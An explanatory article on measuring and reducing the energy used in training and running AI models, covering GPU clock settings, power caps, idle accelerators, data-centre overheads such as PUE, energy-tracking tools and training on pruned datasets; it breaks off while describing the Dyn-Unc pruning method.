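A fixed GPU clock speed that saves energy on larger models can use more on smaller ones. In *Energy-Efficient GPU DVFS for Fine-Tuning of SLMs on Resource-constrained Embedded Devices*, Park, Zholdybayev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine language models on a Jetson board, a small computer for robots and other devices. The clock speed that used the least energy was usually between 510 and 816 MHz, out of a maximum of 1,300 MHz. Fixing the clock at 714 MHz, 0.55 of the maximum, saved over 17% of the energy on nearly every task for models with more than 100 million parameters, and up to 26.7%. For several of the smaller models, it used more energy than the default setting, by almost 10% in the worst case.

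### Lower clocks in reinforcement learning

Nvidia's default control runs its GPUs near their top clock speed even when the work is memory-limited, so lowering the clock can save energy on some jobs with almost no slowdown. Reinforcement learning for language models is a good candidate because it alternates between generating answers, which is often memory-limited, and training the model on the scored answers, which needs more arithmetic.

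*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), a study from Nvidia, sets a separate clock speed for each of the two stages and measures GPU energy per training token. Measuring per token keeps a change in answer length from being mistaken for an effect of the clock speed. Energy per token is total power divided by throughput in tokens per second, so it falls whenever power falls by a larger percentage than throughput.

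In their best result, 8 H100s generated answers and 32 trained the model. Running the generation GPUs at 1,500 MHz and the training GPUs at 1,200 MHz, below their top clock of 1,980 MHz, cut energy per token by 28.2% and throughput by 0.36%, so power must have fallen by about 28.5%. Still lower clocks reduced power further but slowed the job enough to lose much of the energy saving.

Savings were smaller when the same GPUs took turns generating and training. The settings that Sharma and colleagues report for this arrangement saved 5 to 12%, with throughput losses below 2%. When separate groups of GPUs do the two jobs, one group often waits for the other, and slowing a waiting GPU adds no time.

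The best clock settings differed from job to job, and finding them in advance takes many trial runs. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a controller that searches during the job. It tries lower clocks for a few updates, compares the result with what the default setting would have done on the same work, and keeps the setting that uses the least energy while retaining at least 98% of the default speed. Across eight comparisons, the controller saved between 4.1% and 16.9% of the energy, after counting the energy used by the search. The largest saving came with 1.39% lower throughput. In that run the controller saved 14.0% while searching and 22.4% after settling, so longer jobs should save closer to 22.4%.

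The controller results come from one pair of runs per arrangement, whereas the fixed-clock results come from four. Both cover only GPU energy, not the energy used by other processors, the network or cooling. Because the slowdown is so small, the rest of the equipment runs for only slightly longer than before. The whole system would therefore save nearly as many kilowatt-hours as the GPUs alone, but a smaller percentage of its energy.

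### When a power cap does nothing

Operators can also set a power cap, a limit in watts above which the chip lowers its clock speed. Many computing centres use caps because they are simple and protect the electricity supply. A cap has no effect on a chip whose power draw is already below it.

Ma and colleagues tested this on an H200, rated at 700 W, with five language models of about four billion parameters each. The chip drew only 147 to 292 W when it generated text for one user, or short texts for up to 32 users at once. Varying the power cap from 280 to 700 W changed throughput by less than 3%. An operator who lowered the cap from 700 to 400 W and reported a saving of 300 W per chip would have saved no power, because the chip was already drawing less than 400 W.

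Memory limited the speed of token generation, so a slower clock saved energy. Locking the clock at 780 MHz cut the energy of generating about a thousand tokens by 21 to 32%, and reduced throughput by about 1% or less in nearly every case. Raising the clock above 1,590 MHz increased power by about 9% with almost no gain in speed.

Ma and colleagues also found limits to this result. When the chip generated long texts for many users at once, some models raised its power draw to nearly 700 W. A 280 W cap then cut their throughput by up to 44%, and the best cap and the best locked clock used about the same energy. The software also left the chip idle between operations, and software without these gaps would bring its power draw closer to the cap. Afzal and colleagues, from the same computing centre in Erlangen, found a similar pattern in scientific simulations. Many of these never reached the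 power limit on newer GPUs, so clock control saved more energy than caps did.

### Adding accelerators

Spreading a job over more chips shortens it, but the chips need time to exchange results, so twice as many rarely finish in half the time. If N times as many chips make the job S times as fast, then

new energy ÷ old energy = (N ÷ S) × (new power per chip ÷ old power per chip)

Doubling the number of chips for a 1.6-fold speed-up cuts running time by 37.5%. If power per chip stays constant, energy use rises by 25%, because 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25, and it would stay the same only with a two-fold speed-up.

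Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning*, sets out when energy follows N ÷ S alone. The total work must not change with the number of chips, and average power must vary little compared with running time. He fitted a curve to measured speed-ups for data parallelism, in which each chip processes different examples and the chips then combine their results:

S = N ÷ (1 + 0.005 × N^1.266)

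By this curve, a job uses about 16% more energy on 16 chips than on one, and almost twice as much on 64.

Huber and colleagues measured both time and energy when training FourCastNet on 16 and 64 A100s. With 64, training time fell from 41 to 16 hours, but GPU-hours rose by 59%, from 651 to 1,034, and energy rose by 43%, from 136 to 195 kWh. Energy rose less than GPU-hours because each chip processed fewer examples per hour and drew less power. The N ÷ S rule was therefore right about the direction of the change in energy but overestimated the increase.

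Using more chips can also save energy when they share hardware that draws power throughout the job. Huber and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for 100 epochs with both of a server's main processors running, however many of its four GPUs the job used. The main processors accounted for 49% of the energy with one GPU and 27% with four. Total energy fell from roughly 39 to 25 kWh because the processors ran for a shorter time. Beyond one server, each group of four GPUs came with its own main processors, and the advantage disappeared.

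Memory can have a similar effect. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 generative models on H100 and B200 GPUs. Running GPT-OSS 120B, an open language model, on two GPUs instead of one at the same batch size took less time but used more energy. But one H100 had room for only 64 requests at once, while two could handle 2,048, and at that batch size the two GPUs used less energy per token than the single one.

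Energy was close to proportional to GPU-hours within each of Huber and colleagues' series of runs, but the conversion factor differed between jobs. On A100s, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.23 kWh per GPU-hour for FourCastNet and from 0.27 to 0.31 for ResNet-50. GPU-hours are therefore a fair guide to energy for one model on one type of chip, with an error of up to about a quarter. Applying ResNet-50's factor to FourCastNet could overestimate its energy by more than half.

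### Larger batches, lower precision and shorter tests

Many savings come from changing how a trained model runs. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured time and energy for several such changes on the same work. It ran three models that read text and images (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-12B) on two sets of about 2,000 questions that test for social bias, one text-only and one with images. All runs used one A100, and the energy figures come from the chip's own counter.

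In the baseline, the model answered one question at a time using 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in two bytes. The table gives GPU energy as a multiple of that baseline.

| Model and test | Larger batch | 8-bit | 4-bit | Half the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, text | 0.22 | 4.26 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3, text | 0.26 | 1.79 | 1.14 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, text | 0.34 | 2.04 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
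| Qwen2.5, images | 1.15 | 3.33 | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3, images | 0.80 | 1.88 | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, images | 0.37 | 2.06 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

Larger batches cut running time in all six settings but energy in only five. For Qwen2.5 on text, time and energy fell together, from 53.2 to 12.0 minutes and from 0.181 to 0.040 kWh. On images, the same model's time fell by 23.1% but its energy rose by 15.3%. Energy divided by time gives an average power on images of about 229 W for the baseline and 343 W for the larger batch. Because the larger batch drew about 50% more power, it had to finish in less than two-thirds of the baseline time to save energy, but it took 77%.

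Larger batches usually save energy. Chung and colleagues found that power rose with batch size, because more of the chip's circuits were busy, but energy per token could fall by a factor of three to five.

Storing numbers in 8 bits halves the bytes the chip has to read, yet the 8-bit runs used 1.79 to 4.26 times the baseline energy. In the worst case, the run took 8.2 times as long as the baseline and drew about half the power. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) gives a likely reason, which is that the software stores the parameters as 8-bit integers but converts them back to a higher precision before each calculation, adding steps. The 4-bit runs used less energy than the baseline in only two of the six settings, and they lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.05 percentage points in five of the six.

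*Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) reports that Llama3-8B on a small device drew up to 44% less power in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic, but that the 16-bit version used about 23% less energy. The 8-bit version must have taken roughly twice as long, which more than offset its lower power.

Other studies have found that 8-bit arithmetic saves energy, and differences in method explain much of the disagreement. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that bitsandbytes, the library El Kady and colleagues used, saved energy in 8-bit mode, while two other 8-bit methods used more energy than the baseline. But its baseline was 32-bit arithmetic, which moves twice as many bytes as the 16-bit baseline.

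Batch size also affects whether lower precision saves energy. Chung and colleagues compared FP8, an 8-bit format that recent GPUs can multiply directly, with 16-bit arithmetic. With 8 to 16 requests at once, FP8 used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. With 17 to 64, it generated tokens faster in 11 of 13 comparisons but saved energy in only six. With 65 to 256, it used less energy in 11 of 12, by a median of 11%. El Kady and colleagues ran their 8-bit models on one question at a time, where lower precision helps least.

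The most predictable saving came from asking fewer questions. Running half the questions used 50% to 52% of the baseline energy in all six settings, and running an eighth used 12% to 13%. Across all the sizes El Kady and colleagues tested, a straight-line fit to the number of questions accounted for 99.9% of the variation in energy. Accuracy on half the questions stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the full result, but results on the smallest sets depended much more on which questions remained.

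Energy falls in proportion to the number of questions here because the model, precision and batch size do not change, so the time per question and the power stay the same. El Kady and colleagues also kept the same mix of question categories, so the average question was about as long in the short test as in the full one.

Starting the measurement only after the model had loaded also helped. If loading had taken 0.02 kWh, for example, halving the text test for Qwen2.5 would have cut the total from 0.201 to 0.111 kWh, a saving of 45% instead of 50%. The same loading energy would have reduced the percentage saved far more for the smallest test, which used only 0.023 kWh.

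## Waiting hardware, servers and buildings

Loading a model takes the same energy whether the test that follows is long or short. Much of the other energy a data centre uses also depends only loosely on how much useful work it does. Accelerators use energy while they wait for data, servers use it while they wait for requests, and the cooling runs throughout. A method that halves the arithmetic may leave much of this energy use unchanged.

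### Energy proportionality

In *The Case for Energy-Proportional Computing*, the Google engineers Barroso and Hölzle (2007) call a machine energy-proportional if its power rises and falls with the work it does, so that it draws almost nothing when it has almost nothing to do. Even an energy-efficient server of the time drew about half its full power while doing virtually no work. Over six months, more than 5,000 Google servers ran mostly at 10 to 50% of their maximum utilisation.

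Operators had good reasons to keep utilisation low. A service that averages close to 100% has no spare capacity to handle a surge in traffic or a failed machine. Large services also spread their data over many machines to protect against loss, so all of those machines have to stay on even when traffic is low.

A straight line between idle and full power reproduces the figures that Barroso and Hölzle give:

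power = i + (1 − i) × u

If a server draws half its full power when idle, and its power rises linearly with utilisation, it draws 65% of full power when it is 30% busy. It therefore does less than half as much work per joule as it would at full load.

Suppose a more efficient program halves the work of a server that was 40% busy. The server's power draw falls from 70% of its maximum to 60%, so halving the compute saves only 14% of the energy. If the server drew only 10% of its maximum power when idle, the same program would save 39% of the energy. Barroso and Hölzle estimated that servers with such a low idle draw could halve the energy used in data-centre operations.

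In 2007 the main processor's power could fall by more than 70% from its peak at very low activity, compared with less than 50% for memory, 25% for disk drives and 15% for network switches. In AI servers the accelerators draw most of the power, and an idle accelerator's power depends on whether a program is loaded.

### Accelerators that hold a job but do no work

Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power and activity of 756 Nvidia GPUs every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. The GPUs were of six types and belonged to a large academic cluster, where researchers trained models, ran them on fixed sets of inputs and served them to live users. Lei and colleagues sorted each second of GPU time into one of three states:

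- **Deep idle:** the GPU has no program loaded and draws its baseline power. Either no job has reserved it, or a job has reserved it but not yet started using it, for instance while downloading a model.
- **Execution-idle:** a program is loaded, but every available measure of computing and memory activity stays below 5%, and traffic with other devices stays below 1 gigabyte a second, for at least five seconds.
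- **Active:** a program is loaded and the GPU is computing or moving data.

In one job on an L40S, a data-centre GPU, power stayed around 110 W during waits of about ten seconds and dropped to about 35 W only after the program ended. In a separate test, Lei and colleagues extended the wait to 2,048 seconds (about 34 minutes), and power still did not fall. The GPU's clock often stays high while it waits. They hypothesise that the power control is keeping the GPU ready to resume work quickly rather than saving energy during the wait.

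The table gives the shares for jobs that lasted at least two hours, which used 91% of the energy of all jobs.

| State | Share of GPU time | Share of GPU energy |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 61% | 83% |
| Execution-idle | 15% | 10% |
| Deep idle | 24% | 7% |

Excluding deep idle, execution-idle accounted for 19.7% of GPU time and 10.7% of GPU energy, so a second of waiting used about half as much energy as a second of work. Counting all waits of at least one second raises these shares to 23.8% and 13.9%, and counting only those of at least ten seconds lowers them to 15.6% and 8.0%.

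Training jobs spent 13% of their time and 6% of their energy waiting. Jobs that served live users spent 61% of their time and 48% of their energy waiting, because the model has to stay loaded between requests. Two-thirds of individual jobs waited for at most a tenth of their time, while 15% waited for more than half of it.

To look for causes, Lei and colleagues examined up to ten seconds of activity before each wait. In 48% of cases they found heavy traffic between the main processor and the GPU, which fits data loading and preparation. Another 17% had heavy network traffic, which fits reading files from shared storage or exchanging results with other servers, and 2% had heavy traffic over direct links between GPUs. In the remaining 33%, the GPU had only been computing before it stopped, as happens when a service runs out of requests or a training process pauses to synchronise with others.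 Lei and colleagues could not inspect the users' programs, so these causes are likely but unconfirmed.

Waiting and empty GPUs also make rated power a poor basis for estimating energy. All 756 GPUs together used 74,491 kWh, only 41.6% of the figure given by multiplying their rated maximum power by the hours in the period. Even a busy server can draw less than its rated power. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports that a server rated at 10.2 kW, with eight H100 GPUs, never drew more than 8.48 kW in a range of AI jobs, although all eight GPUs were at or near full utilisation when power peaked.

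### What shorter waits save

If faster data loading and better scheduling removed all the execution-idle time, the long jobs in this cluster would take 19.7% less GPU time but use only 10.7% less GPU energy. Training jobs would take 13% less GPU time and use 6% less GPU energy. Even these energy savings would require another job to take over the GPU or someone to switch it off, because an L40S that stays on with no job still draws about a third of the power it drew while waiting.

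Speeding up the computation has the opposite effect. If a new method halves the active time and leaves the waiting time unchanged, GPU time falls by 40% and energy by 45%. Energy falls further because the GPU draws more power when it is active than when it is waiting, and both savings are below 50% because the waiting time remains.

Another approach is to keep the waits but reduce the energy used during them. Lei and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded coding requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an open language model running on L40S GPUs. With default settings, a GPU spent 76% of the replay waiting and used 65% of its energy during that time. They wrote a program that lowered the GPU's clock speed after about three seconds without activity and restored it when work resumed. Each run lasted equally long and served the same number of requests, so lower mean power also means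 lower energy use. The last column gives the time within which 95% of requests finished.

| Setting while waiting | Mean power | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 123.9 W | 2.31 s |
| Lower core clock | 96.4 W (−22%) | 2.99 s (+29%) |
| Lower core and memory clocks | 82.2 W (−34%) | 6.03 s (+160%) |

They also tried sending most of the requests to a few of the eight GPUs in a pool, so that the others could stay at low power. This cut the pool's energy use to 56% of its level when the work was spread evenly, but response times rose by 80% with four busy GPUs and by 93% with two. Average utilisation hardly changed, so two clusters can have nearly the same average utilisation while one uses about 1.8 times as much energy as the other.

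Lowering clock speeds during waits might do less harm in training than in serving, because no user is waiting for each answer, but the tests covered only serving. The financial incentive to do so is small. Lei and colleagues estimate that a month of execution-idle time on a cluster of 756 GPUs cost $944 in electricity at the average American price.

### Filler work in very large training runs

In the largest training runs, some operators deliberately raise the power of waiting chips, because tens of thousands of GPUs compute and then exchange results in step, and their power would otherwise drop together at each pause. On an H100, power drops by about 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply design to smooth the drop.

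Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* why these power swings worry electricity suppliers. At full scale the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. In their recorded training run, the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, close to the natural frequencies of some turbine shafts and long transmission lines. A load that pulses at such a frequency can build up oscillations in the grid and fatigue a generator's shaft. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a data-centre pulse of about 0.4 cycles a second in a year-long record from the American utility Dominion. Analysts first mistook the pulse for a stability problem.

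A second program can keep a GPU's power draw from falling when a training job pauses by multiplying matrices whose results are never used. Choukse and colleagues built such a program, and it slowed the training job by less than 5%. Nvidia's GB200 can do something similar in hardware by holding its power above a minimum that the operator sets. In a simulation based on a recorded training run, a minimum of 90% of rated power, the highest the GB200 allows, raised total energy use by 10.5%.

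Meta uses filler work on a cluster of about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, report that the filler can draw nearly 800 W per GPU. It removes the power pulses from training completely and slows training by less than 3%. They do not give its total energy use. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program on the company's cloud. That program detects pauses within a few milliseconds by using a faster signal than Nvidia's standard power readings.

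Batteries or other energy storage in the server racks could smooth swings in power draw while wasting little energy, by charging during pauses and discharging during computation. They add cost and manufacturing emissions, and storage big enough to smooth the start and end of a run would be very expensive. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend combining rack storage with power control on the GPUs.

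Filler work changes which improvements save energy. When power is nearly constant, energy is nearly proportional to running time, so a run that finishes 20% sooner uses about 20% less energy, whether it spent less time computing or less time waiting. But a change that lowers power without shortening the run saves nothing if power was already at the minimum. Filler also inflates utilisation figures, because the GPU's counters record it as computation. Oracle notes that standard readings make it hard to tell whether a GPU is training or running filler.

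### Servers, spare machines and cooling

Accelerators account for only part of a data centre's electricity use. In Meta's plan for its cluster, 83,000 GPUs at 960 W each take about 80 MW of a 150 MW budget, a little over half. Each rack of 36 GPUs draws up to 56 kW, of which the GPUs and their memory take 34.6 kW, the switches that connect them 9.4 kW, and the main processors and their memory 3.6 kW. The network between racks takes another 8 to 9% of the 150 MW. These are planned peaks, not measured energy, but they show how much equipment a GPU-only measurement leaves out.

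Data storage also adds to the total. Wu, Acun and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Efficiency* that a better cache for training data cut the power demand of one large production cluster by 29%.

Not all of this equipment draws more power when the accelerators do. A server's main processors often run for the whole job regardless of how many GPUs are working, as they did in Huber and colleagues' ResNet-50 runs. Cooling power depends on the weather as well as the load. At Meta's site it rises in summer, when it has exceeded the planned level for short periods.

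Power usage effectiveness (PUE) combines cooling and power losses into one multiplier on the energy used by computing equipment. Google's fleet averages 1.09 (Brandt, 2026, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*), while a 2025 industry survey found an average of 1.54. Google describes the gap as 83% less overhead (0.09 versus 0.54), but total energy use for the same computing is 29% lower (1.09 versus 1.54).

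The fullest published account of these overheads is *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which uses two methods to calculate the energy of a median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025. The narrow method, which follows typical benchmark studies, counts only the accelerators, and only in the 10% of data centres that use the least energy per prompt. The comprehensive method covers the whole fleet and includes the other equipment.

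| Component, watt-hours per prompt | Narrow | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Main processors and memory | not counted | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | not counted | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power losses | not counted | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The comprehensive total is 2.4 times the narrow one. Counting the whole fleet instead of only the best data centres multiplies the accelerator energy by 1.4, because chips elsewhere are less fully used. Including the other equipment multiplies the result by a further 1.7. Google keeps the idle machines as spare capacity for surges in traffic and for failures, a practice that also kept utilisation low in 2007.

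Elsworth and colleagues calculate their median of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt by ranking the Gemini models by average energy per prompt and taking the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. They chose this method because a few prompts, such as very long ones, use far more energy than the rest, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would probably underestimate Gemini's total energy use. The figure also excludes training, data storage, outside networks and users' own devices.

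Google's energy use per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies it started at about 8 watt-hours. Better models account for a factor of 23 and fuller use of machines for 1.4. Emissions per prompt fell by a factor of 44. Emissions from electricity fell by more than energy use because the electricity's carbon intensity also fell by a factor of 1.4, partly through Google's purchases of clean power. Embodied emissions, which Google spreads over the prompts each machine serves, fell by a factor of 36.

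Cutting energy by a factor of 33 saves 97.0%, and cutting emissions by a factor of 44 saves 97.7%. The percentages look almost identical, although emissions per watt-hour fell by a quarter. Savings this large are easier to compare as factors.

Google still cites the 2024 to 2025 comparison on a sustainability page that refers to its 2026 environmental report. Google warns there that energy per prompt can change as it adds models and as people use chatbots differently. The 0.24 watt-hour figure therefore applies to the models and usage of May 2025.

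### How the boundary changes a percentage

The Gemini breakdown can show how one improvement produces different percentage savings. Suppose a change halves the accelerators' power without affecting their speed, for example by running memory-limited work at a lower clock rate. Or suppose it halves the time that accelerators and main processors spend on each prompt, without changing their power. In both cases the spare machines use as much energy as before, and PUE stays at 1.09.

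| What the measurement includes | Before, Wh | Saving if accelerator power halves | Saving if active time halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 | 50% | 50% |
| + main processors and memory | 0.20 | 35% | 50% |
| + idle machines | 0.22 | 32% | 45% |
| + cooling and power losses | 0.24 | 32% | 45% |

A GPU-only measurement shows a 50% saving from either shortening the active time or lowering the GPUs' power. Shortening the active time saves much more electricity overall, because it also cuts the energy used by the CPUs, while lowering the GPUs' power leaves the rest of the server running as before.

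Applying a constant PUE increases the kilowatt-hours saved but leaves the percentage unchanged, which is why the last two rows match. In a real building, part of the overhead may not vary with the load. If none of it did, the overall savings would be 29% and 42%. The direct effect of a small change on a large data centre's overhead is very hard to measure, so most studies apply the average PUE.

### What energy trackers measure

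Most energy figures in machine-learning papers come from software. NVML, Nvidia's management library, reports the power of the whole GPU board, including its memory, but leaves out the CPUs, the server's fans and the building. Its readings cover everything the GPU draws, including during waiting and filler work, but NVML can't break them down by component in a way that works across GPU generations. Lei and colleagues could therefore measure how much energy the waits used but not which part of the chip used it.

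CodeCarbon, an open-source tool, adds the energy used by CPUs and memory to the GPU reading, then multiplies the total by the carbon intensity of the local grid. When it cannot read a processor's energy counter, it estimates the energy from the processor's rated power. Carbontracker takes similar readings and applies an average PUE. It can also measure the first epochs of a training run and predict the total, which works well when the later epochs resemble the first ones.

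Studies that use the same measurement tool can count different hardware. Elsworth and colleagues point out that a 2022 study of the language model BLOOM used CodeCarbon and included main processors and memory, while AI Energy Score, a public rating of models, also uses CodeCarbon but focuses on the GPU. AI Energy Score runs one prompt at a time, which leaves the chip underused. Elsworth and colleagues also found that results from two measurement projects with different methods differed by a factor of six for the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

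AI Energy Score suggests adding 30% for main processors and memory, then applying a PUE of 1.2. For Gemini's 0.14 watt-hours of accelerator energy, this gives 0.22, about 9% below the full figure of 0.24. Doubling the accelerator energy, as *MIT Technology Review* did in its own estimate, gives 0.28, which is 17% too high. Both corrections work tolerably for a large fleet but can be badly wrong elsewhere. In Huber and colleagues' single-GPU runs, the main processors used nearly as much energy as everything else measured, so a 30% allowance would have been far too small.

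Readings can also miss short events. Lei and colleagues sampled once a second, which can smooth out or miss anything shorter. Oracle found NVML's readings, which can arrive tens of milliseconds apart, too slow for controlling filler work. Slow sampling matters much less when measuring the energy of a long, steady job, because errors in individual samples tend to average out.

Dedicated meters have errors too. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently reported more power than an oscilloscope measured on the same supply line. Taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, instead of the maximum, brought the totals close to those from more accurate sensors further up the supply line.

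A meter that always reads 10% too high still gives the correct percentage saving, because it inflates the old and new figures by the same factor. Leaving equipment out of the measurement distorts the percentage saving unless that equipment's energy use falls by the same percentage as the rest.

Estimating energy as running time multiplied by a fixed power is worse for comparing methods, because the estimated energy saving is always the same percentage as the time saving. In Huber and colleagues' comparison of A100 and H100 GPUs, this estimate would have shown a 25% energy saving, but the measured saving was zero.

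## Training on less data

Cutting the training dataset leaves the work per example unchanged, so it should come closer than most changes to reducing operations, time and energy by the same percentage, as halving the number of questions did in El Kady and colleagues' bias tests. Training is more complicated than testing, because a run goes through its dataset many times and because choosing which examples to keep can take as much computation as training on them.

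### Passes and update steps

The number of operations in a training run is

operations = examples × epochs × operations per example

so removing a quarter of the examples removes a quarter of the operations only if the number of epochs stays the same. The number of times the run adjusts the model's parameters is

update steps = examples × epochs ÷ batch size

Suppose a team trains an image classifier on all 1.28 million ImageNet images for 300 epochs, in batches of 1,024. The chip processes 384 million images, counting repeats, in about 375,000 steps. If the team removes a quarter of the images and keeps the 300 epochs, the chip processes 288 million images in about 281,500 steps, which is 25% less work. If the team keeps the 375,000 steps instead, it trains for 400 epochs on the smaller dataset, and the chip processes 384 million images, as before.

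When researchers train on less data, some hold the number of epochs fixed and others the number of steps. *Lightweight Edge Learning via Dataset Pruning* (2026), a proposal for training on small devices, uses fixed epochs in its cost formula, so training cost falls in proportion to the share of data removed. For the ImageNet experiments in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), researchers trained 97 models on all or part of the dataset, each for as many steps as 105 epochs on the full dataset would take. Those experiments show how much a model can learn from fewer distinct pictures, but the runs on small subsets took as much computation as the runs on the full dataset. Combining an accuracy figure from a fixed-step experiment with a cost saving from a fixed-epoch one is therefore misleading, because the model reached that accuracy without the saving.

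If the number of epochs stays fixed, training on less data gives the model fewer updates. According to *InfoBatch* (2023), which proposes a way to skip examples during training, the missing updates can explain why skipping examples at random lowers accuracy.

For language models the relevant quantity is the number of tokens processed. The usual approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed

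and Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, found that a more detailed count came out 12 to 20% higher for the Llama 2 models. The tokens in the formula include repeats, so the size of the store they come from does not matter. A company that filters ten trillion tokens down to one trillion saves training work only if it would otherwise have trained on more than one trillion.

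*Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which models were trained on a half, a quarter or an eighth of a 50-billion-token dataset, with the selected text repeated two, four or eight times so that every run processed 50 billion tokens. The quarter repeated four times gave the lowest error on unseen text, so selection produced a better model for the same training work. To save energy, the team would have to stop training earlier, once the model matched the one trained without selection.

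### Work that stays the same size

A training run also tests the model on held-out examples, saves checkpoints (copies of the parameters from which the run can resume) and loads its software at the start. None of this work depends on the number of training examples.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, timed the training of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on an RTX 4090. Their ImageNet estimates, which include regular tests, work out to 23.3 minutes per epoch on the full dataset, 12.0 minutes on half of it and 7.5 minutes on 30%. Half the data took 52% of the time, and 30% took 32%. About 45 seconds of each epoch did not depend on subset size. That is 3% of an epoch on the full dataset but roughly 40% of an epoch on 5% of the data, so removing 95% of the images would save about 92% of the time.

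### Three networks on three-quarters of ImageNet

Wilson and colleagues removed a random 25% of ImageNet-1K and measured the change in time and energy per epoch. They trained ResNet-50, the smaller ResNet-34 and Swin-T, a transformer for images, three times each for ten epochs on a single A100. The energy figures cover the GPU and the main processor. The last column gives mean power, which is energy divided by time.

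| Network | Minutes per epoch | kWh per epoch | Mean power, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 35.2 → 23.8 (−32%) | 0.2798 → 0.1989 (−29%) | 477 → 501 |
| ResNet-50 | 40.7 → 24.3 (−40%) | 0.3940 → 0.2645 (−33%) | 581 → 653 |
| Swin-T | 58.7 → 44.6 (−24%) | 0.7002 → 0.5300 (−24%) | 716 → 713 |

The two ResNets saved a smaller percentage of energy than of training time because their mean power rose, by 5% for ResNet-34 and 12% for ResNet-50. Swin-T drew almost the same power on both datasets and saved the same percentage of time and energy.

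The operation count fell by 25% for all three models, but ResNet-50's epochs took 40% less time. This means its time per picture also fell, by 20%. Time per picture fell by 10% for ResNet-34 and rose by about 1% for Swin-T. Removing some pictures does not make the others easier to process, so something else in the system must have sped up for the two ResNets.

Wilson and colleagues give no cause. One hypothesis is that the GPU was waiting for pictures when it trained the ResNets. The main processor has to read, decode and crop each picture before the GPU can use it, and a light network can process pictures faster than they arrive. The speeds fit this hypothesis. On the smaller dataset, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 processed 673 and 659 pictures a second, nearly the same rate, although ResNet-50 does more arithmetic per picture. Swin-T processed only about 360 a second on either dataset, so the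 GPU would have waited less. The power figures also fit, since a GPU draws more power on average when it spends less time waiting.

Caching could explain why the images loaded faster. ImageNet-1K takes up 130 gigabytes, and three-quarters of it takes up about 98. If the job's available memory was between those sizes, the server could have kept the smaller dataset in memory after the first epoch, but would have had to keep reading from slower storage for the full one. Other users' traffic on shared storage could also have slowed some runs more than others. Liu and Han warn that loader warm-up, caching and competition for storage distort short timings, particularly on ImageNet.

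If the hypothesis is right, part of the saving did not require removing data. At the speed and power that ResNet-50 reached on the smaller dataset, an epoch on all of ImageNet would take 32.4 minutes and 0.353 kWh, 10% less energy than the measured 0.394 kWh. Removing a quarter of the pictures would then save 25% of the remaining energy. A team can check whether loading slows training by timing a few epochs with the pictures already in memory, or by speeding up the loader first. For their ImageNet runs in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) used an Nvidia library that speeds up loading and preparation.

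Results from another image task are also mixed. *Selectivity Drives Efficiency* (2026) reports training times for visual place recognition, the task of working out where a photograph was taken. Removing 30% of one dataset cut training time from 3.545 to 2.493 hours (29.7%), almost exactly in proportion. Removing 71% of a larger dataset cut it from 19.152 to 3.912 hours (79.6%), so training time per picture fell by about 30%.

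The ImageNet measurements also need careful pairing with accuracy, because Wilson and colleagues measured time and energy on random subsets but took their evidence that accuracy survives from studies of chosen ones. In He and colleagues' study, Swin-T labelled 79.58% of test pictures correctly after training on everything, 79.54% after training on a chosen 75% and 77.82% after training on a random 75%. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Pruning by Information Maximization*, report a similar pattern for ResNet-34: 73.1% on everything, 73.3% on a chosen 70% and 72.2% on a random 70%. The time and energy per epoch should carry over to a chosen subset, because the network processes every picture at the same size. But finding a subset that keeps full accuracy takes work, whereas choosing a random one takes none and loses one to two percentage points of accuracy.

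### The cost of choosing

Dyn-Unc, the method that He and colleagues propose, first trains a model on the whole dataset. After each epoch it records the probability the model gives to each picture's correct label. It then calculates how much that probability varies within every ten-epoch window, averages the result over the run and keeps the pictures with the most variation. This removes pictures that are easy for the model throughout, along with many that it never learns, some of which carry the wrong label.

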